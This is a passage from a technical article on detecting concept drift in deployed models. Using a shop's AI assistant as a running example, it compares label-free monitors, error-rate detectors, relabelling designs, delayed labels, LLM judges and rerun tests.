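| Mixed | 1.211 | 1.944 | 0.736 | 0.380 |
| Pure concept drift | 1.029 | 1.890 | 0.765 | 0.406 |

In all ten years, pure concept drift did not change any signal at all. The covariate and mixed scenarios also had exactly the same signals as each other, like worlds B and C in the shop example.

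This result verifies the proof by construction, because the signals do not use the default labels and so reversing the labels could not have altered them. Solozobov calls it a "structural verification". It is a useful check that no labels leak into the monitoring software, but because Solozobov chose which labels to reverse, it is not independent evidence of how often borrowers' behaviour changes while their features stay the same. The same applies to the matching result Solozobov reports on a set of fraud data.

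From 2012 onwards, all four signals exceeded their thresholds even in the data Solozobov had not altered, and the combined severity score was at its maximum every year. The default rate rose from 13% in 2009 to 25% in 2018. The signals cannot show how much of that rise came from riskier applicants and how much from a higher risk of default among applicants with the same features.

*A benchmark and survey of fully unsupervised concept drift detectors* (Lukats, Zielinski and colleagues, 2024) reviews ten algorithms that need no labels. It tests seven of them on eleven real-world data streams and leaves out three that were too slow or depended on chance. Solozobov cites the benchmark as confirmation that these detectors miss changes in P(Y|X) unless P(X) also changes. Both can change at once in a real stream, so a well-timed alarm does not prove that a detector responded to a change in the answers.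 The proof therefore supports the limit more strongly than any benchmark does.

### Tests on the queries

Label-free methods can still be useful if a further assumption links the log to the correct answers. The simplest methods compare recent inputs with earlier ones and raise an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain. The assumption is that the correct answers change when the inputs do.

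Tan, Shih and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels*, developed a fast version for large data sets. They divide the training data, an earlier reference sample and the new data into batches. They measure the distance from each training batch to a reference batch and to a new batch, then use a t-test to check whether the two sets of distances differ on average. In simulations with a fixed computing budget, their method detected more changes than the alternatives without batches. They state that without labels the method can detect only changes in P(X), whether or not P(Y|X) also changes.

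Some tests that use more than the inputs get stronger results. In *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) inserted artificial drift into a table of about 137.5 million rows from the Turkish online retailer Trendyol. Their best test measured the distance between old and new data across all columns at once. For strong drift, it detected 80.4% of the changes with a false-alarm rate of 3.2%.

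One of the columns was an outcome, so the result does not contradict the proof, although the team describes such tests as unsupervised. The team had constructed that column because the table contained no real outcome. If a company filled it with its model's own predictions, the test would again use only inputs and outputs. Even with the outcome column, the test was unreliable when the team altered fewer than 0.6% of the outcomes.

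In the same study, a test that checked each column separately raised an alarm on all of the changed data and all of the unchanged data. Pullu and colleagues attribute this to columns that resemble identification numbers, combined with how they drew their samples. The shop could have a similar problem because its order numbers rise every week. A test that included them would raise alarms constantly and still miss the new return period.

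### Estimates from the system's confidence

Other methods estimate accuracy from the system's own confidence. The simplest uses average confidence as the estimate, so if the assistant is 91% confident on average, its estimated accuracy is 91%. A more refined method, average thresholded confidence, starts with queries whose answers are known. If the assistant gets 91% of these right, the owner finds the threshold that its confidence exceeds on 91% of the whole set. The estimate of current accuracy is the share of new queries on which its confidence exceeds that threshold.

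Both methods assume that confidence and correctness stay related in the same way, so that answers given with 90% confidence are still right 90% of the time. This is reasonable when customers start to ask harder questions of a familiar kind, because the assistant's confidence may fall with its accuracy. But the relation depends on P(Y|X), and the owner is trying to find out whether P(Y|X) has changed. After 1 June, the share of queries above the threshold is still 91%, so the estimate stays at 91% while true accuracy is 81%.

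Solozobov cites work by Kivimäki and colleagues in which confidence-based estimates approximated true performance without labels, but the relation between confidence and accuracy no longer held under severe drift. In Sanderink's share-ranking study, average thresholded confidence scored an AUROC of 0.474 at recognising bad days, and two related methods scored 0.435, all slightly worse than chance.

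That comparison is weak evidence against the methods. The ranking model did not produce probabilities, so Sanderink had to derive a substitute for confidence. Monitors that used past outcomes also scored only about 0.51 on the same task.

### Disagreement between models

The owner can check a model by sending the same queries to a second model and counting how often their outputs differ. This assumes that the models will disagree more often where the first one has become wrong.

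A method called Detectron trains the second model to agree with the original model on the training data but disagree with it on the new data wherever it can. If it disagrees often, the new data probably lie outside what the original model learned. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) tested Detectron on health survey data. With 2,000 or more new cases, it detected at least 96% of the harmful shifts, but about 60% of its alarms were false. In another 1,700 runs, they gave it 1,000 cases from before any shift had begun, and it raised an alarm in 1,493 of those runs. They were comparing Detectron with their own method, and they note that it was not designed for gradual changes.

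Disagreement between two models can raise false alarms about concept drift. Suppose the new inputs fall in a region where the original model still answers everything correctly. A second model with no training examples from that region can give different answers there without contradicting the training data. The disagreement then shows only that the inputs are unfamiliar.

The proof shows that disagreement between fixed models cannot reveal changes that leave the inputs alone, although Solozobov suggests that concept drift becomes more likely if models start to disagree while the features stay stable. If both assistants learned the 30-day policy, both still say "30 days" in June, and they disagree exactly as often as before.

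Disagreement can reveal the new policy if the second assistant reads the updated policy page, but then the page supplies the ground truth. *Time to Retrain?* (Pham, Premkumar and colleagues, 2024) presents CDSeer, a method that deliberately combines disagreement with outside ground truth. Experts label at most about 1% of recent cases, and CDSeer extends those labels to similar cases. It then trains an "inspector" model on the labelled cases and raises an alarm when the deployed model and the inspector disagree more often. On data from the telecoms company Ericsson, its precision (the share of alarms that were right) was 57.1% higher than that of the best earlier method of this type, which needed about 100 times as many labels. CDSeer can work even when the inputs have not changed, because the experts' labels reflect the new answers.

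### Models that predict errors

Amoukou and colleagues propose a second model that predicts the size of the first model's error on each input. They argue that predicting the error is often easier than predicting the answer, because the second model may only need to recognise the groups of cases on which the first does badly. They use labelled data to choose a threshold, flag every new case whose predicted error exceeds it, and raise an alarm when the share of flagged cases rises far enough.

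Let S = 1 mean that the method flags a case, and let E > q mean that the true error on that case is large. Then

P(E > q) ≥ P(S = 1, E > q) = P(S = 1) − P(S = 1, E ≤ q)

The owner can measure P(S = 1) without labels, but not the last term, which is the share of all cases that the method flags even though their error is small. Amoukou and colleagues assume that this share is no higher after deployment than it was in the original labelled data. Suppose the method flagged 10% of cases in those data, including 2% of all cases that it flagged by mistake. If it later flags 25% and the assumption holds, at least 23% of cases must have large errors.

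In the experiments, the assumption held about half the time, and when it failed the excess was often below one percentage point. Artificial shifts were made by withholding certain groups of cases from training and reintroducing them later, which changes P(X). On these shifts, the method detected 83% of the harmful changes, and 11% of its alarms were false. On census data from different American states and years, it detected only 48% of the harmful changes, but 1.9% of its alarms were false.

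In the shop, this method misses the policy change even though its assumption holds. The change does not alter the queries, so the share of flagged queries stays the same and the alarm is no more likely to fire. The assumption holds because the change does not increase the number of flagged queries that the assistant answers correctly. The guarantee that Amoukou and colleagues prove covers false alarms but not missed changes.

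Sanderink obtained both results with one rule, which averages the predicted errors over 10,000 photographs. When the photographs were artificially corrupted, the rule detected the change with an AUROC of 0.955. When only the labels changed, its AUROC had to be exactly 0.500, because the same photographs produce the same predicted errors.

### How often answers and queries change together

Supporters of label-free monitoring can accept the proof but reply that pairs like worlds A and B are rare. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2024), in *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models*, argue that monitoring inputs makes sense because real events often change inputs and answers together. A recession, for example, could change both who applies for a loan and how likely a given applicant is to repay it. Fast Forward Labs' *Inferring Concept Drift Without Labeled Data* points out that the alternative,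 monitoring accuracy directly, requires a large and immediate supply of labels, which can be too expensive or impossible to obtain.

This is a good argument for using such alarms to decide when to look for labels. Suppose the shop reviews 100 past weeks and finds that correct answers changed in 10 of them. The mix of queries shifted noticeably in 8 of those 10 weeks and in 18 of the other 90. An alarm on the query mix would have caught 80% of the changes, and 8 of its 26 alerts (31%) would have coincided with a changed answer. Such an alarm is worth having if checking the policy page takes a minute.

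But the shop can calculate these figures only if someone has established the correct answers for the 100 weeks. The claim that answers and queries change together is a claim about P(Y|X), so supporting it requires correct answers from the application in question. The claim can also stop being true. Pham and colleagues object that nothing guarantees the two changes will coincide, and Leest and colleagues concede that one can occur without the other or differ from it in severity. They add that an alert for every change in the inputs produces many false alarms, which wear out the engineers on call.

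Their own proposal is to ask experts in advance which events could affect the model, how each would change the inputs, and how the engineers should respond. When the inputs change, software compares the new data with each expected pattern and suggests the most likely event. In simulations, the software identified events more accurately when the experts' estimates were precise. For the shop, an expert might write that a surge of return questions outside the sale season probably means a new policy. The shop would need that note to connect the surge in its log to a change in the correct answer. If the shop shortened the return period without telling anyone and customers asked the same questions as before, there would be no surge, and the owner would find the error only by checking the policy without waiting for an alarm.

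## How to sample correct answers and test them for change

The owner does not have to check every answer, because a random sample is enough. Suppose the assistant handles 100,000 queries a month. The owner picks 200 of them at random, looks up the correct answer to each, and counts how many the assistant got right. Every query has the same chance of selection, so over many such samples the average result equals the accuracy on all 100,000. A single sample will miss that figure by a little. The typical size of the miss is the standard error,

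√(A(1 − A)/n)

where A is the true accuracy and n the number of labels. With an accuracy of 91% and 200 labels, it is 2 percentage points. The amount of traffic does not appear in the formula, so 200 labels tell a shop with 10 million queries about as much as they tell a shop with 100,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many labels.

The owner can use labels to score fresh samples and test whether accuracy has fallen (Design A), or to check whether the correct answers to stored queries have changed (Design B).

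### Design A: scoring fresh samples

The owner draws one random sample of queries from May and another from June, and labels each query with the answer that was correct when the customer asked. The two accuracies will differ somewhat by chance even if nothing has changed. To detect a real change from A₁ to A₂, the owner needs about this many labels in each month:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² · [A₁(1 − A₁) + A₂(1 − A₂)] / (A₁ − A₂)²

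Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, counting both apparent rises and apparent falls. Setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change (80% power). For the fall from 91% to 81% on 1 June, the formula gives 7.85 × (0.0819 + 0.1539)/0.01, or about 185 labels per month. For a fall from 91% to 90%, it gives about 13,500. Small falls need far more labels because the formula divides by the square of the difference in accuracy.

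If the owner already knows the May accuracy almost exactly from a long record, about 80 new labels in June are enough to detect the fall to 81%. Testing topics separately can require even fewer labels. A random sample of 185 queries contains only 18 or 19 return questions, and the others mostly add noise. Accuracy on the return questions alone falls from 100% to 0%, so a handful of labels would be enough to detect the problem. But an owner who tests 50 topics separately every week at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a week.

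*Concept drift detection in delayed and partially labeled data streams* (Alencar, Cassales and colleagues, 2026) describes STEPD, an automated relative of design A. STEPD compares accuracy on the most recent labelled examples with overall accuracy and treats a significant fall as a sign of drift. With either method, a system change or a query shift can cause the same fall, so the cause still needs to be diagnosed.

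### Design B: relabelling stored queries

For design B, the owner stores a random sample of May queries with their correct answers, then determines the correct answers to the same queries again in June. Each stored query has to include all of X, such as the order details attached to the message. The comparison doesn't use the assistant's outputs or new queries from June, so neither an edit to the assistant's instructions nor a change in what customers ask can affect the result.

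Suppose the correct answer has changed for a share d of the stored queries. The chance that n randomly chosen queries include none with a changed answer is (1 − d)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, n must be at least ln 0.05/ln(1 − d), or roughly 3/d. That is 29 queries if 10% of the answers have changed and 299 if 1% have.

These numbers are much smaller than those for design A, but the criteria differ. Design A's 185 labels give an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Design B's 29 queries give a 95% chance of finding at least one changed answer. If the labels contain no errors, design B cannot raise a false alarm, because one changed answer is proof of change, but the owner cannot tell from it how much has changed. The table includes an 80% criterion for design B to make the comparison fairer.

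| Correct answers that changed | Fall in accuracy | Design A, labels per month (80% chance) | Design B, queries relabelled (80% chance) | Design B, queries relabelled (95% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% to 81% | 185 | 16 | 29 |
| 1% | 91% to 90% | 13,500 | 161 | 299 |

Most of the remaining gap comes from the assistant's ordinary mistakes. It was wrong on 9% of queries before the policy changed, and in design A those errors make the new ones harder to detect. Design B compares each query with itself, so those earlier errors cancel out.

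The savings depend on having the old labels, which somebody had to produce. Design B also misses queries that are not in the store. If the shop starts a loyalty scheme in June and customers ask about it, no May query covers it. The owner can reduce this gap by adding recent queries to the store each month.

Labeling errors weaken design B far more than the table suggests. Suppose an annotator gives a wrong label 2% of the time, independently each time. The May and June labels for an unchanged query then disagree about 4% of the time. Among 29 unchanged queries, the chance of at least one disagreement is 1 − 0.96²⁹, or 69%. An owner who treated every disagreement as drift would raise a false alarm in most months.

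The owner now has to check whether there are more disagreements than annotator error would produce. If the owner samples 50 queries and raises the alarm at five or more disagreements, the false-alarm rate is about 5%. If 10% of the answers have changed, the expected disagreement rate rises from 4% to almost 14%, and this rule detects the change about 83% of the time. If only 1% have changed, the rate rises from 4% to about 5%. Detecting that with 80% power takes around 2,800 queries, compared with 161 when the labels are error-free.

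These calculations assume that the owner knows the 4% rate, for instance because two annotators labelled the same queries on the same day. An easier remedy is to send each disagreement to someone who checks the policy itself. This adds little work, because 29 unchanged queries will produce about one disagreement on average.

### Alarms that follow the error rate

Monthly comparisons suit an owner who labels in batches. If labels arrive one at a time, software can update the error rate after each one. *Learning with Drift Detection* (Gama, Medas and colleagues, 2004) proposed a rule of this kind, the Drift Detection Method. After i labels, it computes the share of errors so far, p, and its standard deviation, s = √(p(1 − p)/i). It stores the values of p and s from when their sum was lowest. The rule gives a warning when the current p + s reaches the stored p plus two stored standard deviations,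 and it declares drift at three.

Suppose the assistant has made 90 errors in 1,000 labelled queries and p + s is now at its lowest. The stored p is 9% and the stored s is 0.905 percentage points, so the alarm level is 9 + 3 × 0.905, or about 11.7%. The return policy then changes and the error rate rises to 19%. After m more labels, the expected share of errors is

p = (90 + 0.19m)/(1,000 + m)

The sum p + s crosses the warning level after about 100 more labels. It crosses the alarm level after about 225, when p is 10.8% and s is 0.9 points. These figures follow the average path, and chance can make the alarm come earlier or later.

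Detection takes 225 labels because p includes all the errors since monitoring began. If the stable period had lasted 10,000 labels instead of 1,000, detection would take about 600. A longer stable period slows this detector, even though it also moves the alarm level closer to the normal error rate.

When the alarm sounds, the method trains a new model on the examples that arrived since the warning. Gama and colleagues tested this on eight artificial datasets in which the concept changed every 1,000 examples. On their version of the STAGGER problem, a neural network's final error was 35.1% without the detector and 0.2% with it. But for a perceptron, a much simpler model, the detector made little difference on most of the datasets and slightly raised the error on three.

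They also used 45,312 half-hourly records from the electricity market in New South Wales to predict whether prices would move above or below their recent average. For the final day of data, a decision tree trained on all earlier records had an error of 18.7%. Training only on records the detector had selected reduced the error to 10.4%, which matched the best result from an exhaustive search over starting dates. This shows that the detector chose useful training data, but nobody knows when drift occurred in those records, so it doesn't show whether the detector dated the changes correctly. On census data from a single point in time, the method never raised an alarm. This is encouraging, but one dataset isn't enough to estimate the false-alarm rate reliably.

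Later detectors use the errors differently. The Early Drift Detection Method tracks the distance between errors, which in the shop falls from an average of 11 queries to about 5. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) recommends it over the original method for gradual changes but not for sudden ones, and notes that noise can trigger false alarms. ADWIN keeps a window of recent errors and compares the error rates in its older and newer parts, so a long history with few errors has less influence on the result.

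An older method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, forgets good performance altogether. Alencar and colleagues give its rule as

g_t = max(0, g_{t−1} + e_t − δ)

where e_t is 1 if the t-th labelled answer was wrong and 0 if it was right. The owner sets δ between the normal error rate and the rate worth detecting, and the alarm sounds when g passes a limit τ. Take δ = 0.135 and τ = 8. At an error rate of 9%, the sum loses 0.045 per label on average and keeps returning to zero. At 19% it gains 0.055 per label, so it reaches 8 after about 145 labels, however long the assistant had been performing well.

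### Testing again and again

An owner who runs a test at the 5% level every week for a year has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. The 5% false alarm rate in design A applies to one test at a sample size fixed in advance, not to checking the results every day and stopping as soon as they seem significant.

Sequential tests solve this by controlling the chance of a false alarm over the whole period of monitoring. One way to build such a test is to keep a score that starts at 1. The owner multiplies the score by 0.19/0.09, about 2.11, for each wrong answer, and by 0.81/0.91, about 0.89, for each right one. At an error rate of 9%, the average multiplier is

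0.09 × (0.19/0.09) + 0.91 × (0.81/0.91) = 0.19 + 0.81 = 1

so the score has no tendency to grow on average. A theorem of probability then limits the chance that it ever reaches 20 to 1 in 20. The owner can look after every label and stop at any time, and the total risk of a false alarm stays at or below 5%. If the error rate is 19% from the start, the score typically reaches 20 after about 63 labels.

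The guarantee slows detection, because the score shrinks towards zero during months of normal performance and has to climb back after a change. The owner can prevent this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, but the 5% limit on false alarms then no longer holds. With an alarm level of 1,000, the guarantee is instead that at least 1,000 labels pass on average before a false alarm. The logarithm of this score is, after rounding, the CUSUM in the previous example, which had a delay of about 145 labels.

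A statistically convincing rise in error may still be too small to matter. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021) therefore set out to detect only changes that raise the model's expected loss by enough to matter. The shop could, for example, tolerate an error rate of 10% but not 12%. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023) apply their own sequential method to the same goal in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*. On average, their method detects larger rises in loss sooner.

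Other sequential tests, such as conformal test martingales, look for any change in the data. These martingales are running scores, like the one above, that grow when the data stop looking like draws from one unchanging distribution. Prinster and colleagues (2025) point out in *WATCH* that the standard versions cannot distinguish query shift from concept drift, even with labels. They develop a weighted version and note that earlier work on concept drift with these methods covered only classification with a limited number of classes. The assistant's free-form answers fit that setting only if the owner first reduces each one to right or wrong.

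### When the error rate misleads

*From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler, 2022) reviews detectors that track a model's performance and counts it as an advantage that they react only when performance changes. This reduces false alarms for an owner who cares only about accuracy. But it is a weakness for an owner who wants to know whether the correct answers have changed, because a fixed model's error rate can change without concept drift and can stay the same when drift occurs.

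In their 2022 paper on decision boundaries, Hinder and colleagues tested the effect of query shift alone. They used eight synthetic and three real datasets and eight types of model. They switched labels to create concept drift. To create query shift, they divided the inputs into regions and drew the training and test data from different regions. They repeated each experiment 1,000 times. Query shift alone significantly reduced accuracy for every model and dataset, apart from two inconclusive cases with linear models. A detector that monitors errors would have raised alarms even though no correct answer had changed.

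Many correct answers can change while accuracy barely moves. Suppose all of the assistant's errors in May come from telling customers that the shop delivers to Norway, which is false, and 9% of queries ask about this. On 1 June the shop cuts the return period and begins to deliver to Norway. The assistant's answers about returns become wrong and its answers about Norway become right, so accuracy falls from 91% to 90%. Design A needs about 13,500 labels per month to detect that fall. The correct answers have changed for 19% of queries, however, so design B needs only 15 labels for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them.

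The error can stay the same even when the correct answers change. Suppose a model forecasts a 50% chance that a parcel will arrive the next day. The forecast is off by 0.5 whether or not the parcel arrives, so its squared error is always 0.25. If the courier improves and the share of next-day arrivals rises from 50% to 90%, the squared error is still 0.25, although a forecast of 90% would now have an expected squared error of 0.09.

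Hinder and colleagues prove that a rise in error reliably signals a need to retrain under two conditions. The lowest achievable error must be the same in both periods, and the training method must approach the best available model as its data grow. A model trained on the old data then does worse on the new data exactly when retraining would help. The courier example breaks the first condition because the lowest achievable error fell from 0.25 to 0.09, and the alarm did not go off when retraining would have helped. The condition also fails when deliveries become less predictable, because the error then rises even if the old answer is still the best one.

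Comparing the best models for two periods tests for concept drift more exactly than following one model's error. The theorem mentioned under "model drift", from the same paper, is based on this comparison. It covers yes-or-no outcomes, squared error and a flexible enough type of model, where the input X is a list of real numbers and time runs over an interval. Under these conditions, concept drift occurs exactly when no single model performs close to the best possible level in both of two time windows. This means that, for some positive amount C, every model of the type exceeds the best achievable error by more than C in at least one of the two windows. The type is flexible enough if its models, which forecast the probability that Y is 1, can approximate, as closely as desired, any continuous function that is zero outside a bounded region.

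Expected squared error is the squared distance between the forecast and the true probability P(Y = 1|X), averaged over the inputs, plus the unpredictability of the outcome, which no model can reduce. The best forecast is therefore P(Y = 1|X) itself. One flexible model can come arbitrarily close to it in every window if that probability never changes. If it does change, at least two windows need different forecasts. The proof in the appendix has "virtual drift" where the theorem has "real drift".

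The theorem concerns true distributions and the best possible models. In practice, an owner has limited labels and an only partly fitted model, so two trained models can also differ by chance.

### Uncertain outcomes and inputs that never repeat

The return question is easy to test even with few labels, because customers ask it in the same form every week and it has one correct answer on any date. The parcel question has two possible answers. If 80% of parcels arrive the next day, two outcomes for the same kind of query differ 32% of the time without any drift. If the share falls to 70%, an outcome from before the change and one from after it differ 38% of the time, so relabelling individual queries reveals little. The owner has to compare the share of "yes" outcomes across many parcels in each period. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% takes about 290 outcomes per period at the usual 5% significance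 level and 80% power.

Continuous inputs add another difficulty, because the same query may never occur twice. For example, the shop offers free delivery on orders of $50 or more. Few orders have exactly the same value, so the owner groups those between $40 and $60. In May, 40% of the orders in this group qualify, and in June 60% do. The rule is the same and customers have only placed slightly larger orders, but the correct answers appear to have changed. Narrower groups reduce this error but contain fewer labels, so the percentages vary more by chance.

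Even careful choice of groups does not remove the problem completely. Concept drift is absent when Y is independent of the date given X, so a general test for drift is a test of conditional independence. Shah and Peters proved in 2020 that, for continuous variables and without further assumptions, a test that keeps its false-alarm rate at or below 5% for every distribution without drift will detect any given form of drift at most 5% of the time. The theorem already assumes that the tester sees the outcomes, so having labels does not remove this limit.

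Practical tests therefore have to assume something about how answers depend on queries. A common assumption is that the probability of "yes" changes smoothly with the input, which makes it informative to compare neighbouring cases. The free-delivery rule violates this assumption at $50, where the answer jumps from "no" to "yes". The owner can include the jump in the model if they already know the rule, but not if they are trying to discover it from labels.

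### Labels that arrive late

These calculations don't account for when labels arrive. Bayram and colleagues say the main challenge for detectors that track performance is the need for quick feedback. Žliobaitė (2010), in *Change with Delayed Labeling*, examined which changes an owner can detect before the labels arrive. Alencar and colleagues report that a change in P(Y|X) alone is not one of them, which is consistent with the proof about worlds A and B. If labels take 30 days to arrive and such a change happens on 1 June, the owner cannot detect it from labels until July, however sensitive the test is.

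Delay also mixes labels from before and after a change. A label that arrives on 10 June may belong to a query from 11 May, when the 30-day policy still applied. The owner should sort labels by query date, because sorting them by arrival date would make the change on 1 June look gradual or late.

Alencar and colleagues show the effect of delayed labels on an artificial stream of 100,000 examples with four sudden changes. The model restarts whenever ADWIN signals drift. Its accuracy was 81.12% with immediate labels and 66.33% with delayed ones. In this set-up, the delay both postpones the alarm and leaves the restarted model without recent examples. The comparison doesn't separate the losses from these two effects, and it covers only one stream.

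The delay between a change and a new model can be long, even at a well-organised company. In *On the Impact of Industrial Delays when Mitigating Distribution Drifts*, Simonetto, Cordy and colleagues studied a model that helps the bank BGL BNP Paribas accept or refuse transactions. A label typically takes 10 days to arrive, and a new model takes another 28 days to pass the bank's checks and enter service. The dataset holds 1,093,587 transactions from 5.6 years, or about 535 a day. Even if the first new label revealed a change, the old model would handle about 20,000 transactions before its replacement was ready. Simonetto and colleagues found that evaluations that ignore these delays overestimate how well drift detectors limit the loss of performance, by up to 39.86% in the bank's case.

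In card fraud, a bank may learn that a transaction was fraudulent only when the customer reports it days or weeks later. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (Solozobov, 2026) simulated periods of 30 to 180 days without labels on about 590,000 transactions. Solozobov chose these lengths for the experiment and did not measure how long fraud labels take. Concept drift that left the inputs unchanged went undetected, as it did with the Lending Club loans. On Solozobov's own scale for the quality of the available evidence, the score at day 60 was 0.242 with concept drift and 0.418 without it. Solozobov could calculate this difference because the experiment introduced the drift, but a bank still waiting for labels could not.

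Some labels may also arrive sooner than others. A bank can label a payment as fraud when the customer complains, but it can label a payment as genuine only after enough time has passed without a complaint. Nearly all the labels that exist after one week will therefore be "fraud". The bank can avoid this distortion by allowing the same waiting time for every month's payments. For example, it could compare the labels for May payments as they stood 60 days after each payment with those for June payments after the same 60 days.

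### Labels for only some decisions

Some cases never get a label. A bank learns whether an applicant will repay only if it grants the loan, and fraud investigators may check only the payments that a model has flagged. Suppose the bank refuses everyone whose estimated risk of default is above 10%, and a change in the economy makes many of those people reliable borrowers. The correct forecast for them has changed, but the bank cannot detect this from the borrowers it accepts, however many labels it collects.

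Labelling only the answers that customers complain about skews the sample in a similar way. Suppose again that 2% of customers who receive a wrong answer complain, and 0.1% of those who receive a right one. An average May week has 1,000 queries, with 90 wrong answers and 910 right ones, so the owner would receive 1.8 complaints about wrong answers and 0.9 about right ones. From these complaints alone, the owner would estimate an error rate of 66%, when the true rate is 9%. After the policy changes, the estimate would be 82% and the true rate 19%. The estimate rises with the true rate here, but it would also rise if the true rate stayed the same and customers with wrong answers became more likely to complain.

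The owner can correct for unequal selection if every query had a known, nonzero chance of being labelled. Each labelled query is weighted by one divided by that chance. Suppose customers complain about the answers to five of the 1,000 queries in a June week, and four of those answers are wrong. The owner labels all five, along with a random 50 of the other 995 queries. The five each count once, and each of the 50 counts for 995/50, or 19.9 queries. If nine of the 50 are wrong, the estimated error rate is (4 + 9 × 19.9)/1,000, or 18.3%, which is close to the true 19%.

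The same correction works if the owner deliberately labels more of the queries that would be most useful for training. It cannot work for the refused borrowers, because their chance of receiving a label is zero. To learn about them, the bank has to grant a random sample of the loans it would normally refuse and accept the cost of the extra defaults. A fraud team can learn about unflagged payments more cheaply, by investigating a small random share of them.

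### Labels from a language model

Some owners use a second language model as a judge to mark the assistant's answers right or wrong. It can mark thousands of answers in the time an annotator needs for a few. But a judge trained before 1 June may have learned the 30-day policy. In design A, such a judge would keep marking "30 days" as correct, and measured accuracy would stay at 91% while true accuracy fell to 81%. In design B, it would give the stored return questions the same labels as in May, so the owner would find no changes however many queries the judge relabelled.

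When the owner corrects the assistant, the outdated judge marks "14 days" as wrong, so measured accuracy falls to 81% while true accuracy returns to 91%. An owner who trusted the judge might reverse the correction.

Giving the judge the policy page removes this error if the page is up to date and the judge follows it rather than what it learned in training. If a newer model replaces the judge after the May answers are marked, a change in the June scores may only reflect the two models' different standards. The owner can check this by having both models mark the same answers to the same dated queries.

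Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method that combines many machine labels with a few trusted ones. Let m be 1 if the judge marks an answer as wrong and 0 otherwise, and let w be the same for a trusted annotator. The judge marks N queries, and the annotator and the judge both mark a random n from the same period. The estimated error rate is

(1/N) Σ mᵢ + (1/n) Σ (wⱼ − mⱼ)

The first term is the error rate according to the judge. The second is the average amount by which the judge understates it.

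Suppose the outdated judge marks 10,000 June answers and finds 9% of them wrong. The annotator marks 200 others and finds 38 wrong, while the judge finds 18 of the same 200 wrong. The 20 answers they disagree on are all to return questions. Adding the correction of 20/200, or 10 percentage points, raises the estimate to 19%, which is the true error rate. Its standard error is about 2.1 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for the 200 trusted labels alone. Without the judge, the owner would need about 335 trusted labels for the same precision.

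The trusted labels have to be new. In May the judge was right about returns, so a correction calculated then would be close to zero, and applying it to the June answers would give an estimated error rate of about 9%. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) applies this combination of machine and trusted labels to monitoring deployed models, where the correction has to be updated as the data changes. More machine labels cannot replace new trusted ones. If the judge marked a million June answers instead of 10,000, the standard error would still be about 2.1 points, because almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 answers the annotator checked.

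## How to separate changed answers from a changed system and a changed mix of queries

When accuracy falls, the owner can check for each possible cause separately. Relabelling stored queries shows whether the correct answers have changed, and comparing the query logs of two periods shows whether the mix of queries has changed. A change in the system, Q_t(output|X), is the easiest to find because the owner can observe both the queries and the outputs. The owner sends the same queries to the system on two dates and compares the outputs, which doesn't require knowing the correct answers.

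### Comparing outputs on two dates

The comparison has to allow for ordinary variation between runs. A language model usually picks each word at random from the likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0 the model should always pick the most likely word, but in practice its outputs still vary. Nicholson (2026), in *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, sent identical prompts to two models 20 or 30 times at temperature 0. The number of distinct outputs averaged 24% of the number of runs (about seven different texts in 30 runs) for gpt-4o-mini, which OpenAI serves over the internet, and 9% for llama3.1-8b, which Nicholson ran locally. At temperature 0.7, almost every run produced a new text.

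These figures count any change in wording as a different output. "You have 30 days" and "The return period is 30 days" would count as two outputs, so the owner should extract the answer from each output and compare only the answers. But the queries have to be exactly the same. When Nicholson replaced a few words with synonyms, the figure for gpt-4o-mini rose from 24% to 57%. If the assistant's instructions insert today's date, a rerun has to insert the date of the original run instead.

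Suppose the owner sends one query several times in May and several times in June. Let B be the share of May–June pairs of outputs that disagree, and let W_May and W_June be the shares of pairs within each month that disagree. The excess disagreement is

D = B − (W_May + W_June)/2

If the assistant answers the parcel question "yes" in 80% of runs and "no" in the rest, two runs disagree 32% of the time. B, W_May and W_June are then all about 0.32, and D is about zero. An owner who looked only at B might think a third of the answers had changed.

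With many runs, D approaches

½ Σ_y (Q_May(y|x) − Q_June(y|x))²

which is zero only if each answer is exactly as likely in June as in May. Suppose the assistant always said "30 days" in May, but in June it says "14 days" in 40% of runs. Then B is 0.4, W_May is 0 and W_June is 0.48, so D is 0.16. The owner can average D over all the stored queries to get one figure for the whole system.

A permutation test shows whether D is larger than chance would explain. If nothing has changed, the labels "May" and "June" are interchangeable, so the owner shuffles them and recalculates D. With five runs in each month, the ten outputs can be labeled in 252 ways. If all five May outputs are "30 days" and all five June outputs are "14 days", only two of the 252 labelings give a D that large, so the p-value is 2/252, or 0.8%. With many queries, software shuffles the labels within each query thousands of times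 and counts how often the average D reaches the observed value.

Shuffling single outputs assumes that the runs are independent, but all the runs on one day may share a server or a software version. The owner can instead spread the runs over several days in each month and shuffle whole days. As with relabelling, the owner needs about 299 randomly chosen queries to be fairly sure of catching an edit that affects only 1% of all queries.

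### How small a change a rerun can detect

A rerun that finds no change means little unless the owner knows how large a change it could have missed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, worked this out for tests of a model's "disposition", its stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests. The tests ran on two open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and a third model classified their replies.

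Kaplan first ran a null test in which each of 40 combinations of model and settings answered every question twice, so the true difference between the two samples was zero. On questions about self-interest, such as whether the model would decline resources it did not need, the 95% confidence interval wrongly excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, the number expected by chance. Most of the noise came from the models rather than the classifier, which gave the same label to 98.5% of 600 replies when it scored them a second time. Asking more questions would therefore improve precision more than finding a better classifier.

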